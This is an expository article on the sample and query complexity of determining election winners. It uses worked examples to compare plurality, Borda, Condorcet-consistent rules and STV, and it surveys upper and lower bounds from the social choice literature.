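# How Many Sampled Voters Are Needed to Find an Election Winner, and What Statistics About Their Rankings Can and Cannot Reveal

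## Rankings, voting rules and the ways of observing voters

Social choice theory studies how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. In the standard case, an election, every voter ranks the candidates from best to worst, and a voting rule picks a winner from these rankings. Most of the theory assumes that every voter submits a complete ranking. A pollster, however, has only a sample of voters. An online forum such as Polis, where participants react to statements written by other participants, may hold thousands of statements, far more than anyone would rank, as Shah and Yu (2026) note in *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions*. In both settings, the goal is to use partial information to identify the winner that a complete count would produce. How much information is enough depends on the voting rule, how close the contest is, and which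 questions voters answer.

### Rankings and profiles

A ranking puts all the candidates in order, without ties. It is transitive, so someone who ranks a above b and b above c also ranks a above c. There are six possible rankings of three candidates and 3,628,800 of ten. A full ballot is one voter's complete ranking, and a profile gives the share of the population that holds each ranking. Many papers instead define a profile as a list with one ranking per voter. *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz, 2024) uses shares, and points out that the two definitions are equivalent as long as it does not matter who cast which ballot. It does not matter for any of the rules discussed here, so a profile of 100 voters also describes a million voters with the same shares.

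In real elections, voters often rank only some of the candidates. New York City's 2021 mayoral primary, one of the elections examined in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026), had 13 candidates, and voters could rank at most five.

Take 100 voters and three candidates, a, b and c:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | a | b | c |
| 35 | c | b | a |
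| 25 | b | c | a |

### Five rules, three winners

A voting rule is a function that takes a profile and returns the winner, or the tied winners. A positional scoring rule gives a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking and elects the candidate with the highest total. Plurality, the most common rule in political elections, gives one point for first place and nothing for any other. In the example, candidate a wins under plurality with 40 points, ahead of c with 35 and b with 25, although 60 of the 100 voters rank a last.

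The Borda count, which goes back to the eighteenth-century French theorist Jean-Charles de Borda, gives m − 1 points for first place among m candidates, m − 2 for second place, and so on down to zero. With three candidates the points are 2, 1 and 0. Candidate b gets 40 + 35 + 2 × 25 = 125 points, c gets 95 and a gets 80. Borda therefore elects b, who has the fewest first places but whom nobody ranked last.

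Borda's contemporary, the Marquis de Condorcet, compared candidates two at a time. Here 60 voters prefer b to a, and 65 prefer b to c. A candidate who beats every rival by majority in this way is the Condorcet winner. The same pairwise counts give the Borda scores. Each voter gives b one point for every candidate they rank below b, so b's score is 60 + 65 = 125.

The Borda and Condorcet winners can still differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters. Candidate C beats every rival head-to-head, including B by 11 votes to 10, but B gets 44 Borda points to C's 38.

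A voting rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. These rules differ in how they choose a winner when there isn't one. Copeland's rule gives a candidate one point for each rival beaten and, in the usual version, half a point for each tie. Maximin, which some authors call minimax, scores each candidate by their worst contest. A candidate's margin against a rival is the number of voters who prefer the candidate minus the number who prefer the rival. The candidate's score is the smallest of these margins, and the highest score wins.

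Single transferable vote (STV) works in rounds. Americans know its one-winner form as instant runoff or ranked-choice voting. Each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate on it. In the example, b is eliminated first, b's 25 ballots go to c, and c beats a by 60 to 40.

| Rule | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
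| Plurality | 40 | 25 | 35 | a |
| Borda | 80 | 125 | 95 | b |
| Copeland | 0 | 2 | 1 | b |
| Maximin | −20 | 20 | −30 | b |
| STV, last round | 40 | out | 60 | c |

Something very like this happened in the 2009 mayoral race in Burlington, Vermont. McCune and McCune (2021), in *The Curious Case of the 2021 Minneapolis Ward 2 City Council Election*, give the counts after the two weakest candidates were eliminated. Kurt Wright had 3,297 first-place votes, Bob Kiss 2,982 and Andy Montroll 2,554. Instant runoff therefore eliminated Montroll, and Kiss beat Wright by 4,314 to 4,064. Yet Montroll would have won head to head against both Kiss (4,067 to 3,477) and Wright (4,597 to 3,668), and he had the most Borda points.

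The Minneapolis election in their title had no Condorcet winner. Voters preferred Yusra Arab to Cam Gordon by 4,324 to 4,098, Gordon to Robin Worlobah by 3,708 to 3,635, and Worlobah to Arab by 4,056 to 4,037. Such cycles are rare in public elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in all but two of 538 American ranked-choice elections. In 22,309 internet polls the proportion was only 73.6 per cent. Those polls tend to be small (the ones with a Condorcet winner averaged 33 ballots). Exact ties between two candidates are more likely when few people vote, and they probably account for part of the gap.

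### The margin of victory

The margin of victory is the smallest number of ballots that must change for the winner to change. In the example, a leads c by five first places under plurality. Each ballot that switches from a to c cuts the lead by two, so a is still ahead 38 to 37 after two switches, and a third puts c ahead 38 to 37. The margin is therefore 3 ballots, or 0.03 as a fraction of all voters, a fraction usually written ε.

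The same ballots have different margins under other rules. Under Borda, b leads c by 30 points, and changing a ballot from b, c, a to c, a, b reduces that lead by three. Ten such changes produce only a tie, so 11 ballots have to change for b to lose. Under STV, the exact margin is 6, although c wins the last round by 60 to 40, a last-round margin of ten ballots. If six of c's supporters moved b into first place, c would have 29 first places to b's 31 and would be eliminated first, and b would then beat a. Because the two margins can differ, *Efficient Computation of Exact IRV Margins* (2015) lists them separately in its table of 29 American instant-runoff elections.

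Computing the margin can be hard even when every ballot is known. Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026) collect the known results in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for plurality and the other scoring rules, but the problem is NP-hard for maximin and STV, so no such algorithm exists for those two rules unless P = NP.

If a single vote decides an election, a sample may miss it, and only a complete count is safe. In *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections*, Bhattacharyya and Dey (2018) therefore consider elections with n voters and a margin of at least εn. They require the predicted winner to be correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated chance of error, and assume nothing else about how people vote. The sample complexity of a voting rule is the smallest number of randomly drawn voters with which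 some method meets this requirement.

Allowing a small chance of error greatly reduces the number of voters who must be sampled. Shah and Yu show that nobody can be certain of the plurality winner after hearing from fewer than half the voters, since the rest could all favour some other candidate. But Bhattacharyya and Dey prove that, for every rule that depends only on the shares, a fixed number of randomly sampled voters is enough for an electorate of any size when ε, δ and the number of candidates are fixed.

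### Four kinds of access

Their results concern sampled full ballots, where each randomly chosen voter reveals a complete ranking. Researchers can imitate this by drawing ballots at random from the cast vote record, the file of all ballots in a past election. These draws behave like a poll in which every voter had the same chance of selection. Actual pollsters only approach that condition. One firm that polled the New York primary weighted its responses by age, education, borough, voting history and other factors to make them resemble the likely electorate.

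Halpern and colleagues study t-queries, each of which names at most t candidates and returns the exact share of the population that ranks them in each possible order. In the example, the query {a, b} returns 40 per cent for a above b and 60 per cent for b above a. A real survey can only estimate these shares. The idealisation is useful mainly for negative results, because anything that can't be determined from the exact shares can't be determined from estimates of them either.

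Query complexity is the smallest number of questions of a stated type with which some method can find the winner. The type must be stated because some questions reveal much more than others. One t-query yields a table for the whole population, while one question in Shah and Yu's model yields a single voter's next favourite candidate.

A more realistic survey asks each sampled voter one small question. Bentert and Skowron (2019), in *Comparing Election Methods Where Each Voter Ranks Only Few Candidates*, give every voter a random set of ℓ candidates to rank, and score each candidate by its average result among the voters who ranked it. With ℓ = 2 this estimates Borda scores. A candidate in place p of a voter's ranking stands above m − p of its m − 1 rivals, so it beats a random rival with probability (m − p)/(m − 1), which is the Borda points for place p divided by m − 1. They compare this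 design with truncated ballots, on which voters rank their own ℓ favourites.

One can also know the full distribution of rankings and still not know who won. In Filmus and Oren's *Efficient Voting via The Top-k Elicitation Scheme*, the decision maker knows the probability of every ranking. Voters' rankings are drawn independently from that distribution, but the decision maker sees only the top k places of each and must predict the winner under the voters' full rankings. In *Probabilistic Inference of Winners in Elections by Independent Random Voters* (2021), each voter's ranking is fixed but the voter turns out with some probability, so each candidate has only a probability of winning.

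### Which observations reveal more

Some of these ways of observing voters are strictly more informative than others. Removing candidates from a full ballot leaves the order of the rest unchanged, so a sampled full ballot answers every question about fewer candidates and is strictly more informative than the same voter's answer to one such question. For the same reason, exact shares for larger sets of candidates determine the exact shares for smaller ones. Halpern and colleagues observe that exact shares are also strictly more informative than sampled answers to the same questions. Anyone who has the shares can simulate random voters by drawing from them, whereas a finite sample only approximates the shares.

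Neither sampled full ballots nor exact shares for small sets are always more informative than the other. If b beats a by one vote among a million, exact pairwise shares reveal it, but no sample of reasonable size will. A decent sample of full ballots gives a good estimate of who has the most first places, which even exact pairwise shares may not determine. Exact shares are always at least as informative as a sample only when t reaches m, because a single query about all the candidates then returns the entire profile.

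Truncated ballots do not fit into the order either; Halpern and colleagues call them "technically incomparable" with their own queries. First choices alone determine the plurality winner, but in the 100-voter example they don't determine whether b or c would win head to head, because the 40 voters who put a first have not said which of the two they rank second. Pairwise shares determine the winner of that contest but not the plurality winner.

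A fully known distribution determines the exact answer to every t-query about the population it describes, so no other observation can add information about that population. When the goal is to find the winner among the voters who were drawn, however, the distribution gives only each candidate's probability of winning. A sample of the actual ballots, or exact pairwise shares computed from them, can then add information that the distribution lacks.

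### Too few voters, or the wrong question

A survey may get the winner wrong because it sampled too few people. Suppose a pollster wants to find the plurality winner and collects full ballots at random from a large population with the shares in the example. In a sample of 100 voters, c finishes ahead of a about one time in four. With 1,000 voters this happens about three times in a hundred, and with 10,000 almost never. The error becomes rarer because a's expected lead over c in a sample of n voters is 0.05n, which grows faster than the lead's standard deviation of about 0.86√n.

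More voters do not help if the answers leave out what the rule needs. Here is a second population beside the original one, in per cent:

| Ranking | Original population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 40 | 20 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 20 |
| b, c, a | 25 | 25 |
| c, a, b | 0 | 20 |
| c, b, a | 35 | 15 |

In both populations, 60 per cent of voters prefer b to a, 65 per cent prefer b to c, and 60 per cent prefer c to a. The two profiles are therefore indistinguishable under pairwise questions, meaning that every permitted question has the same answer in both. But a wins the original population under plurality, with 40 per cent of first places, and b wins the second, with 45 per cent. The STV winner also changes, from c to b.

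Suppose each sampled voter compares one pair of candidates. The answers have the same probabilities in both populations, so any method of choosing a winner from them picks a with the same probability p in both, and picks b with probability at most 1 − p. Since a is the plurality winner in one population and b in the other, the method is right no more than half the time in at least one of them, however many voters are sampled. These answers are enough for rules that need only pairwise counts. The Borda scores are 125, 95 and 80 per hundred voters in both populations, and b wins under Copeland and maximin in both. Halpern and colleagues prove that asking each voter about more candidates does not, in general, make the plurality winner identifiable unless the question covers every candidate.

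Asking voters for their first choice does distinguish the two populations quickly, since a's share is 40 per cent in one and 20 per cent in the other. Asking the same voter about all three pairs also works, because the three answers together make up a full ranking. A survey that asks each voter about only one pair cannot show how the answers to different pairs combine in individual rankings, and plurality and STV require that information in this example.

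## How many full ballots are enough, and how many are unavoidable

When a pollster collects full ballots, the only remaining question is how many to sample. Bhattacharyya and Dey call this the (ε, δ)-winner determination problem. In an election with n voters, m candidates and a margin of at least εn, the pollster may look up the full ballots of any voters and must name the winner with probability at least 1 − δ. The probability is only over the pollster's random choices, so the guarantee must hold for every profile with the required margin. The pollster must know ε beforehand.

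The upper bounds come from analysing the obvious method, which is to draw ballots at random with replacement, apply the voting rule to the sample as if it were the whole electorate, and announce the winner.

### From accurate shares to the right winner

Start with a single share, such as the proportion of voters who put candidate a first. Each sampled ballot counts as 1 if a is on top and 0 otherwise. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities between 0 and 1, limits the chance that the share in a sample of s ballots misses the true share by η or more:

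Pr(error ≥ η) ≤ 2 exp(−2sη²)

With ten candidates, ten shares have to be right at once. The union bound covers this: the chance that at least one of several things goes wrong is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. It holds even when the errors depend on one another, as they do here, because all ten shares come from the same ballots. For m shares, the chance of any error of η or more is therefore at most 2m exp(−2sη²), which falls to δ when

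s = ln(2m/δ) / (2η²)

To estimate ten shares to within 5 points at 95 per cent confidence, set η and δ to 0.05. The logarithm of 400 is 5.99, and dividing by 0.005 gives 1,199 ballots after rounding up. The formula does not depend on population size, so 1,199 ballots are enough for a town of 20,000 or a country of 200 million. (Hoeffding's inequality also holds for draws without replacement, which is how polls work.) Increasing the number of shares has little effect, since a hundred shares take 1,659 ballots and a thousand take 2,120. Greater accuracy requires many more ballots, with ten shares to within one point taking 29,958.

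The margin of victory determines how accurately a sample must estimate the candidates' shares to identify the winner. Changing one ballot can cut a plurality lead by two votes, so a margin of εn means a lead of about 2εn. If the sample estimates every share to within ε, the winner stays in front. With a margin of 5 per cent of voters, or a lead of ten points, the same 1,199 ballots are enough to identify the plurality winner among ten candidates with 95 per cent probability.

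The other upper bounds have the same structure. Each rule depends on certain shares or averages, and a lemma shows how far apart these must be when the margin is εn. The sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of shares or averages being estimated, but with the square of the accuracy required, so most of the differences between rules come from the accuracy.

### Rules that add up points

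Suppose w wins under Borda or any other positional scoring rule, and changing fewer than εn ballots cannot unseat w. For any rival z, at least about εn ballots must rank w above z, because otherwise swapping the two on all of those ballots would unseat w with too few changes. Replacing one such ballot with a ballot that has z first and w last closes the gap between them by at least the value of a first place. Since fewer than εn of these replacements cannot unseat w, w's lead over z must be worth at least about εn first places.

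So on a scale where first place is worth 1, the average scores of w and z differ by at least ε. Knowing every average to within ε/2 is enough, and Hoeffding's inequality, applied as before, gives (2/ε²) ln(2m/δ) ballots, or 4,794 for ten candidates when ε and δ are 0.05. Dey's doctoral thesis, *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2016), gives the theorems with explicit constants. It uses an accuracy of ε/3 and gets (9/(2ε²)) ln(2m/δ), or 10,785 ballots. Both bounds grow like log(m)/ε² and do not depend on the points for each place.

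For plurality, the bound does not depend on m at all. The union bound treats an error as equally likely in every share, but first-place shares sum to one, so only a few candidates can have large shares, and small shares vary little from sample to sample. In a sample of 1,000 ballots, the standard deviation is 1.5 points for a candidate with 40 per cent of first places and 0.1 points for a candidate with 0.1 per cent. Bhattacharyya and Dey add up the chances of error over all candidates and argue that the total is largest when one candidate has every first place, as if there were only one share to estimate. *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (Dey, Kar and Sanyal, 2022) states the resulting bound as (3/ε²) ln(2/δ). At ε = δ = 0.05, this is 4,427 ballots for any number of candidates.

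Their argument relies on a version of the Chernoff bound that holds only for errors no larger than the share itself, so it does not cover candidates whose share is below ε. The conclusion can still be proved another way, which Bhattacharyya and Dey mention as apparently folklore in statistics. This proof lists the candidates in any order and keeps a running total of their shares. The modern form of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality shows that the probability of any of these totals being off by more than η is at most 2 exp(−2sη²), the same bound that applies to a single share. Each candidate's share is the difference between two neighbouring totals, so totals accurate to ε/2 give shares accurate to ε. This takes (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) ballots, or 2,952.

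For ten candidates, the plain union bound is still better, at 1,199. The bound without m is smaller only above 64,000 candidates. Independence from m is therefore mainly of theoretical interest for plurality, because a logarithm grows so slowly that removing it saves little for any realistic number of candidates.

The k-approval rule lies between plurality and Borda and gives one point to each of a voter's top k candidates. The shares sum to k, so at most k candidates can have shares near 1, and the sample size grows like log(k/δ)/ε². In their introduction, Bhattacharyya and Dey report a surprising jump in the sample complexity by a factor of log m when k goes from a vanishing share of m to a constant share. Their own theorems imply that this factor separates the two ends of the range, with gradual growth in between. With a million candidates, log k is half of log m at k = 1,000 and two thirds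 of it at k = 10,000. Dey's thesis omits the remark about a jump.

The growth stops before k = m − 1, where every voter in effect vetoes one candidate. Each losing candidate must then have at least about εn vetoes, because otherwise moving those vetoes to other candidates would make that candidate win. There are only n vetoes in total, so with a margin of 5 per cent there can be at most 20 losers. When each voter vetoes k candidates, Dey proves a bound of (9/2ε²) ln(2k/δ), which again does not depend on m.

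### Rules that compare candidates or count places

Maximin depends on m(m − 1)/2 head-to-head contests. If a ballot ranks the winner w above w's toughest opponent, replacing it with one that ranks the rival z first and w last lowers w's worst margin by two votes and lowers none of z's. A margin of victory of εn therefore requires a lead of about 2εn in maximin score. That means estimating to within ε/2, for each pair, the share of voters who prefer one candidate to the other. The union bound over all pairs gives (2/ε²) ln(m(m − 1)/δ) ballots, which is 5,997 for ten candidates in the running example. Estimating roughly m² quantities instead of m only doubles the logarithm, so the order remains log(m)/ε².

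The Bucklin rule counts first places, then first and second places together, and so on, until some candidate has been counted on more than half the ballots. The result depends on the share of voters who rank each candidate in their top j places, for every j. There are again fewer than m² of these shares, and estimating each to within about ε/3 is enough, so Bucklin needs a sample of the same order as maximin.

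Plurality with runoff sends the two candidates with the most first places to a head-to-head final. Dey's bound on the sample size, (27/ε²) ln(4/δ), does not grow with the number of candidates m, even though any pair could be the finalists. One way to see why is to split the sample in two. The first half picks the finalists, and the second half, drawn afterwards, only has to decide between them. A third candidate who is nearly level with the true runner-up may reach the sampled final instead. But the winner must clearly beat that candidate too, because otherwise changing a few ballots would put the third candidate in the final and changing a few more would make that candidate win.

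### Why Copeland and STV have weaker bounds

Copeland's rule also uses only the pairwise contests, but a win by one vote counts as much as a landslide, so a lead in Copeland points may rest on several narrow wins. Suppose a rival x would overtake w if a number of contests each shifted slightly. Changing one ballot to put x first and w last can shift many of these contests at once, but only those in which the voter previously ranked the pair the opposite way. In each contest that has to shift, at least half the voters rank the pair that way, so some voter does so in at least half of these contests. Changing that voter's ballot shifts at least half of them, a second ballot shifts at least half of the rest, and about log m ballots are enough to shift them all.

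The margin of victory can thus be about log m times the shift that each contest needs, as Lirong Xia proved in 2012. A margin of εn therefore guarantees only that the result survives shifts of about ε/log m in the contests. Estimating the contests that accurately multiplies the number of samples needed by log² m, and the union bound over pairs contributes another factor of log m, which gives the log³ m in the bound for Copeland.

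Under STV, we must use the sample to determine who is eliminated in every round. With m candidates, those who remain could form any of about 2ᵐ sets, and for each set we must estimate the share of voters who rank each candidate first among those remaining. The sample size needed to estimate all of these shares grows with the logarithm of their number. There are up to m2ᵐ of them, and the logarithm of m2ᵐ is roughly proportional to m, so this alone gives the sample size one factor of m.

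The required accuracy contributes two more factors of m. For any elimination order that ends with the wrong winner, each round has a gap, which is the difference in first places between the candidate eliminated and the candidate who actually had the fewest. Bhattacharyya and Dey prove that these gaps add up to at least the margin of victory, because changing that many ballots would produce the order. In the 100-voter example with candidates a, b and c, eliminating c and then a would make b the winner. The gaps are 10 and 0, and the exact margin is 6. If the margin is at least εn, one of the m − 1 gaps must be at least εn/(m − 1). A sample can therefore produce the wrong winner only if some candidate's share of first places in it is off by about ε/2m. The sample size grows with the inverse square of this accuracy, which contributes m², so the whole bound grows like m³/ε².

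### A bound for every rule

For every rule that depends only on the profile, Bhattacharyya and Dey estimate the share of each of the m! rankings. If each share is accurate to about ε/m!, the errors add up to less than ε, so changing fewer than εn ballots would turn the true profile into the sampled one, and the winner is the same. The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, which gives the bound a factor of m!². For ten candidates in the running example, the bound is about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ ballots, tens of millions of times the population of the earth.

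The square comes from the proof technique and is avoidable. The union bound prepares for the worst error in every ranking at the same time, but only the total error matters. On average, the share of ballots that one would have to change to turn the true profile into the sampled one is at most ½√(m!/s). A sample of order m!/ε² is therefore enough for fixed δ. More exactly, and ignoring rounding, it takes

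s = (½√(m!) + √(½ ln(1/δ)))² / ε²

With five candidates and ε = δ = 0.05, the general formula gives 17,962 ballots, which is enough for STV, Copeland and every other voting rule. Dey's rule-specific bounds for the same case are about 263,000 for STV and 744,000 for Copeland. For STV, the general formula gives the smaller number for up to seven candidates.

These numbers measure how many ballots are needed, not how long the computation takes. Kemeny's rule elects the top candidate in the ranking that disagrees least with the voters, and finding that winner is NP-hard even from a complete set of ballots. A large enough sample still has the same Kemeny winner as the complete set, however long that winner takes to compute.

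The table gives the bounds from Dey's thesis, except for the plurality bound, which Dey and colleagues state. The lower bounds leave out constant factors, and those with log m or log k treat δ as a constant. The last column is for ten candidates with ε = δ = 0.05.

| Rule | Enough | Unavoidable (order) | Enough in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | (3/ε²) ln(2/δ) | log(1/δ)/ε² | 4,427 |
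| Plurality with runoff | (27/ε²) ln(4/δ) | log(1/δ)/ε² | 47,326 |
| k-approval | (9/2ε²) ln(2k/δ) | log(k + 1)/ε², for k up to 0.999m | 9,537 (k = 5) |
| k-veto | (9/2ε²) ln(2k/δ) | log(1/δ)/ε² | 6,640 (k = 1) |
| Borda | (9/2ε²) ln(2m/δ) | log(m)/ε² | 10,785 |
| Maximin | (9/2ε²) ln(2m/δ) | log(m)/ε² | 10,785 |
| Bucklin | (9/2ε²) ln(2m/δ) | log(m)/ε² | 10,785 |
| Copeland | (25/2ε²) ln³(2m/δ) | log(m)/ε² | 1.08 million |
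| STV | (3m²/ε²)(m ln 2 + ln(2m/δ)) | log(1/δ)/ε² | 1.55 million |
| Any rule that depends only on shares | (9m!²/2ε²) ln(2m!/δ) | log(1/δ)/ε², if it is majority rule for two candidates | 4.5 × 10¹⁷ |

### Telling two coins apart

Another method might need fewer ballots than running the rule on a random sample, but there is a limit, which an example with two candidates shows. In election X, a share ½ + ε of the voters prefers a to b. In election Y, the same share prefers b to a. Both have a margin of εn, but their winners differ, so a pollster who can find the winner can tell X from Y. If the voters are in random order, choosing whom to ask does not help. In a large electorate, each ballot is then like one toss of a coin that lands on a with probability ½ + ε in X and ½ − ε in Y.

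For each possible sequence of s ballots, let P be its probability in X and Q its probability in Y. After seeing the sequence, the pollster has to name a or b. Naming a is wrong in Y and adds Q to the chance of error there, while naming b is wrong in X and adds P to the chance of error there. The two chances of error therefore add up to at least Σ min(P, Q), summed over all sequences. If each chance of error is at most δ, then Σ min(P, Q) is at most 2δ.

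The remaining step is to show that the sum stays large when s is small. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

(Σ√(PQ))² ≤ Σ min(P, Q) × Σ max(P, Q) ≤ 2 Σ min(P, Q) ≤ 4δ

The left side is easy to compute, because the tosses are independent. For one toss, Σ√(PQ) is 2√((½ + ε)(½ − ε)), which equals √(1 − 4ε²). For s tosses, the square of the sum is (1 − 4ε²)ˢ. This has to be at most 4δ, so

s ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) / (−ln(1 − 4ε²)) ≈ ln(1/(4δ)) / (4ε²)

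At ε = δ = 0.05, every method needs at least 161 ballots. The best method here, naming the candidate who leads in the sample, needs about 270 by the normal approximation. The one-sided Hoeffding inequality guarantees that 600 are enough. All three numbers grow with 1/ε², so halving the margin quadruples the sample under any method.

Bhattacharyya and Dey take the two-coin bound from earlier work on sampling. The explicit form in Dey's thesis, ln(1/(8e√π δ))/(4ε²), is positive only when δ is below about 0.026, so it gives no information at 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05). With two candidates, every rule in the table is majority rule, so the bound applies to all of them.

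### Many profiles that look alike

The argument based on telling two coins apart does not produce the log m factor in the bounds for Borda and maximin. To get that factor, Bhattacharyya and Dey construct m profiles that are hard to distinguish, each with a different winner.

Let m be even and θ be a small number. In profile i, candidate cᵢ is in the top half of a ballot with probability (1 + θ)/2, and everything else about the ballot is random. Candidate cᵢ then beats each rival by at least θn/2 votes. Changing one ballot shifts cᵢ's lead over a rival by at most two votes, so cᵢ remains the Condorcet winner until at least θn/4 ballots have changed. The margin of victory is therefore at least θ/4 of all voters under any Condorcet-consistent rule, such as maximin or Copeland, and at least θ/8 under Borda. A pollster who can find the winner can identify which of the m profiles the ballots came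 from.

How much one ballot helps to identify the profile it came from depends on how different the profiles are. The usual measure of how far a distribution μ is from a distribution ν is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of μ(x) ln(μ(x)/ν(x)) over all rankings x. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of several profiles is their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from their mean distribution. It equals the average information that one random ballot gives about which profile it came from.

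In this family, the common average is the profile in which all rankings are equally frequent, because every ranking has exactly half the candidates in its top half. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is therefore

((1 + θ)/2) ln(1 + θ) + ((1 − θ)/2) ln(1 − θ)

which is at most θ². Picking out one of m equally likely profiles takes about ln m units of information, and s ballots supply at most s times the divergence. Bhattacharyya and Dey use a lemma of this kind that Ziv Bar-Yossef proved in 2003. Fano's inequality gives an explicit version:

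s ≥ ((1 − δ) ln m − ln 2) / (Jensen–Shannon divergence)

For a Condorcet-consistent rule with a margin of 5 per cent, θ is 0.2 and the divergence is 0.020. With δ = 0.05, at least 292 ballots are needed for 1,000 candidates and at least 618 for a million. For ten candidates, the two-coin bound of 161 ballots is stronger.

The same construction fails for plurality because first places reveal the winner after too few ballots. Suppose one of 1,000 candidates gets an extra tenth of the first places while the rest are spread evenly, which again gives a margin of about 5 per cent. One ballot now carries 0.37 units of information instead of 0.020, since a candidate who tops two or three ballots in a small sample is almost certainly the favourite. Under Borda or maximin, the winner's advantage consists of slightly better places on many ballots, which is hard to distinguish from chance variation among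 the other 999 candidates.

The published proof for k-approval boosts one of k + 1 candidates but doesn't account for the rivals' gains from the extra ballots, which reduce the lead to only ε/k. Using 2k candidates restores a lead of more than ε/2 whenever k is at most m/2, so a lower bound of order log(k)/ε² holds for those k. The calculation for Bucklin in Bhattacharyya and Dey's paper is also wrong, and Dey's thesis uses a different family of profiles instead.

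### Where the bounds meet

For Borda, maximin and Bucklin, the upper and lower bounds agree up to a constant factor. Bhattacharyya and Dey state this for constant δ, but their two lower bounds imply that it also holds when δ varies. One lower bound is of order log(1/δ)/ε² and the other is of order log(m)/ε². The larger is at least half their sum, and that sum matches the upper bound up to a constant factor. The bounds for plurality and plurality with runoff also agree up to a constant factor.

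The sample complexity of scoring rules in general is unsettled. An upper bound of order log(m)/ε² holds for all of them, but plurality and veto need fewer samples. Bhattacharyya and Dey ask whether some simple property of the points, such as the number of positions that earn any, determines the sample complexity. They also leave open which voting rules, whether or not they are scoring rules, have a sample complexity that depends on neither m nor n.

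For Copeland, the bounds differ by a factor of log² m. The gap for STV is much wider, because its upper bound grows like m³ while its lower bound comes from the two-candidate case and does not grow with m. In the ten-candidate example, at least 161 ballots are necessary and 1.55 million are enough. The proofs give no reason to think STV needs close to 1.55 million, since the analysis requires accurate shares for all 2ᵐ sets of candidates, even though any one count goes through only m − 1 rounds.

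Later work has not closed either gap. Dey and colleagues listed k-approval, Borda, approval voting, maximin, a simplified Bucklin rule and plurality with runoff as the rules whose sample complexity Bhattacharyya and Dey had resolved, but did not list Copeland or STV. In 2024, Iceland, Kahng and Saber returned to STV in *Sampling Winners in Ranked Choice Voting*, but with a stricter requirement. They studied how many ballots must be drawn, without replacement, for the sampled winner to be right every time.

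For an election with n voters and m candidates, where the winner has x first places and the margin of victory is M ballots, Iceland and colleagues prove that the smaller of 2(n − x) + 1 and (m − 1)(n − 2M) + 1 ballots is enough. For example, if 6,500 of 10,000 voters put the winner first, any 7,001 ballots include at most 3,500 with someone else on top, so the winner has an outright majority of them. But the first formula is below a full count only when the winner has more than half of all first places. With three candidates, the second is below a full count only when the margin exceeds a quarter of the electorate. Because Iceland and colleagues allow no chance of error, their result does not narrow the gap in the (ε, δ) problem.

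### Biased draws and elections by district

All of these bounds assume that every voter has the same chance of selection. Dey and colleagues relax this assumption for plurality by letting the chances differ from uniform by γ in total variation distance, which means that a share γ of the probability falls on the wrong voters. If γ is much smaller than ε, a sample of order log(1/δ)/(ε − γ)² is still enough. With a margin of 5 per cent and a bias of 1 per cent, the sample has to be 56 per cent larger than it would without bias. No sample is large enough once the bias is as big as the margin, because the wrong candidate may be level or ahead among the voters the pollster tends to reach.

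The bounds also assume that only the shares in the whole electorate matter. In a parliamentary system such as India's, the party that wins the most districts wins the election, so the result can change if the same ballots are distributed differently among districts. For elections where each district is decided by plurality, Dey and colleagues give a method that, ignoring logarithmic factors, draws about 1/ε² districts and about 1/ε² ballots from each, or about 1/ε⁴ ballots in total. They prove that any method that draws a fixed number of districts and a fixed number of ballots from each needs both numbers to be of order 1/ε², even with two candidates and districts of equal size.

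Two cases show why. Suppose a wins slightly more than half the districts, all by landslides. A few ballots are enough to call each district, but it takes about 1/ε² districts to see that a has won the majority. Now suppose a narrowly wins 60 per cent of the districts and loses the other 40 per cent by landslides. With too few ballots from each district, nearly half of the narrow wins look like losses, and b seems to have won close to 70 per cent of the districts. Drawing more districts would make the pollster more confident, wrongly, that b is the winner.

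## Close elections and unknown margins

The bounds on sampled full ballots assume that the pollster knows how close the election can be. Without that knowledge, even one unseen ballot can matter. Suppose 501 of 1,001 voters prefer a to b and the other 500 prefer b to a. A pollster who has seen all but one ballot will find a 500 to 500 tie slightly more than half the time, and the missing ballot then decides the election.

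A random sample also cannot establish that two candidates are exactly tied. If 10,000 sampled voters split 5,000 to 5,000, the race is probably close, but a population in which candidate a has 50.001 per cent would produce that sample with almost the same probability. Ruling out smaller leads takes more ballots, and the smallest possible lead, as a share of the votes, shrinks as the population grows. With exact access, the single query {a, b} determines whether the candidates are tied, because it returns exactly 50 per cent only if they are.

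### All the ballots but one

Micha and Shah, in *Can We Predict the Election Outcome from Sampled Votes?*, measure how well a sample predicts a result when no margin is guaranteed. They draw k of the n full ballots without replacement and apply a positional scoring rule to them to predict the whole order of the candidates by score that the same or another scoring rule would give on all n. If candidates tie, the rule returns every order that fits the scores, and a prediction is correct if every order from the sample is also an order from the full count. A sample may therefore break a tie in the full count, but it must not tie two candidates whose full scores differ.

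The accuracy on a given profile is the probability of a correct prediction. A rule's worst-case predictability is the accuracy that the best scoring rule can guarantee on every profile. Micha and Shah prove that worst-case predictability is zero for every positional scoring rule except plurality and veto when one of n and k is odd, the other is even, and there are at least seven candidates. Five candidates are enough for rules that give all the middle places the same points. The odd/even condition always holds when k = n − 1, so the result covers a pollster who misses a single ballot.

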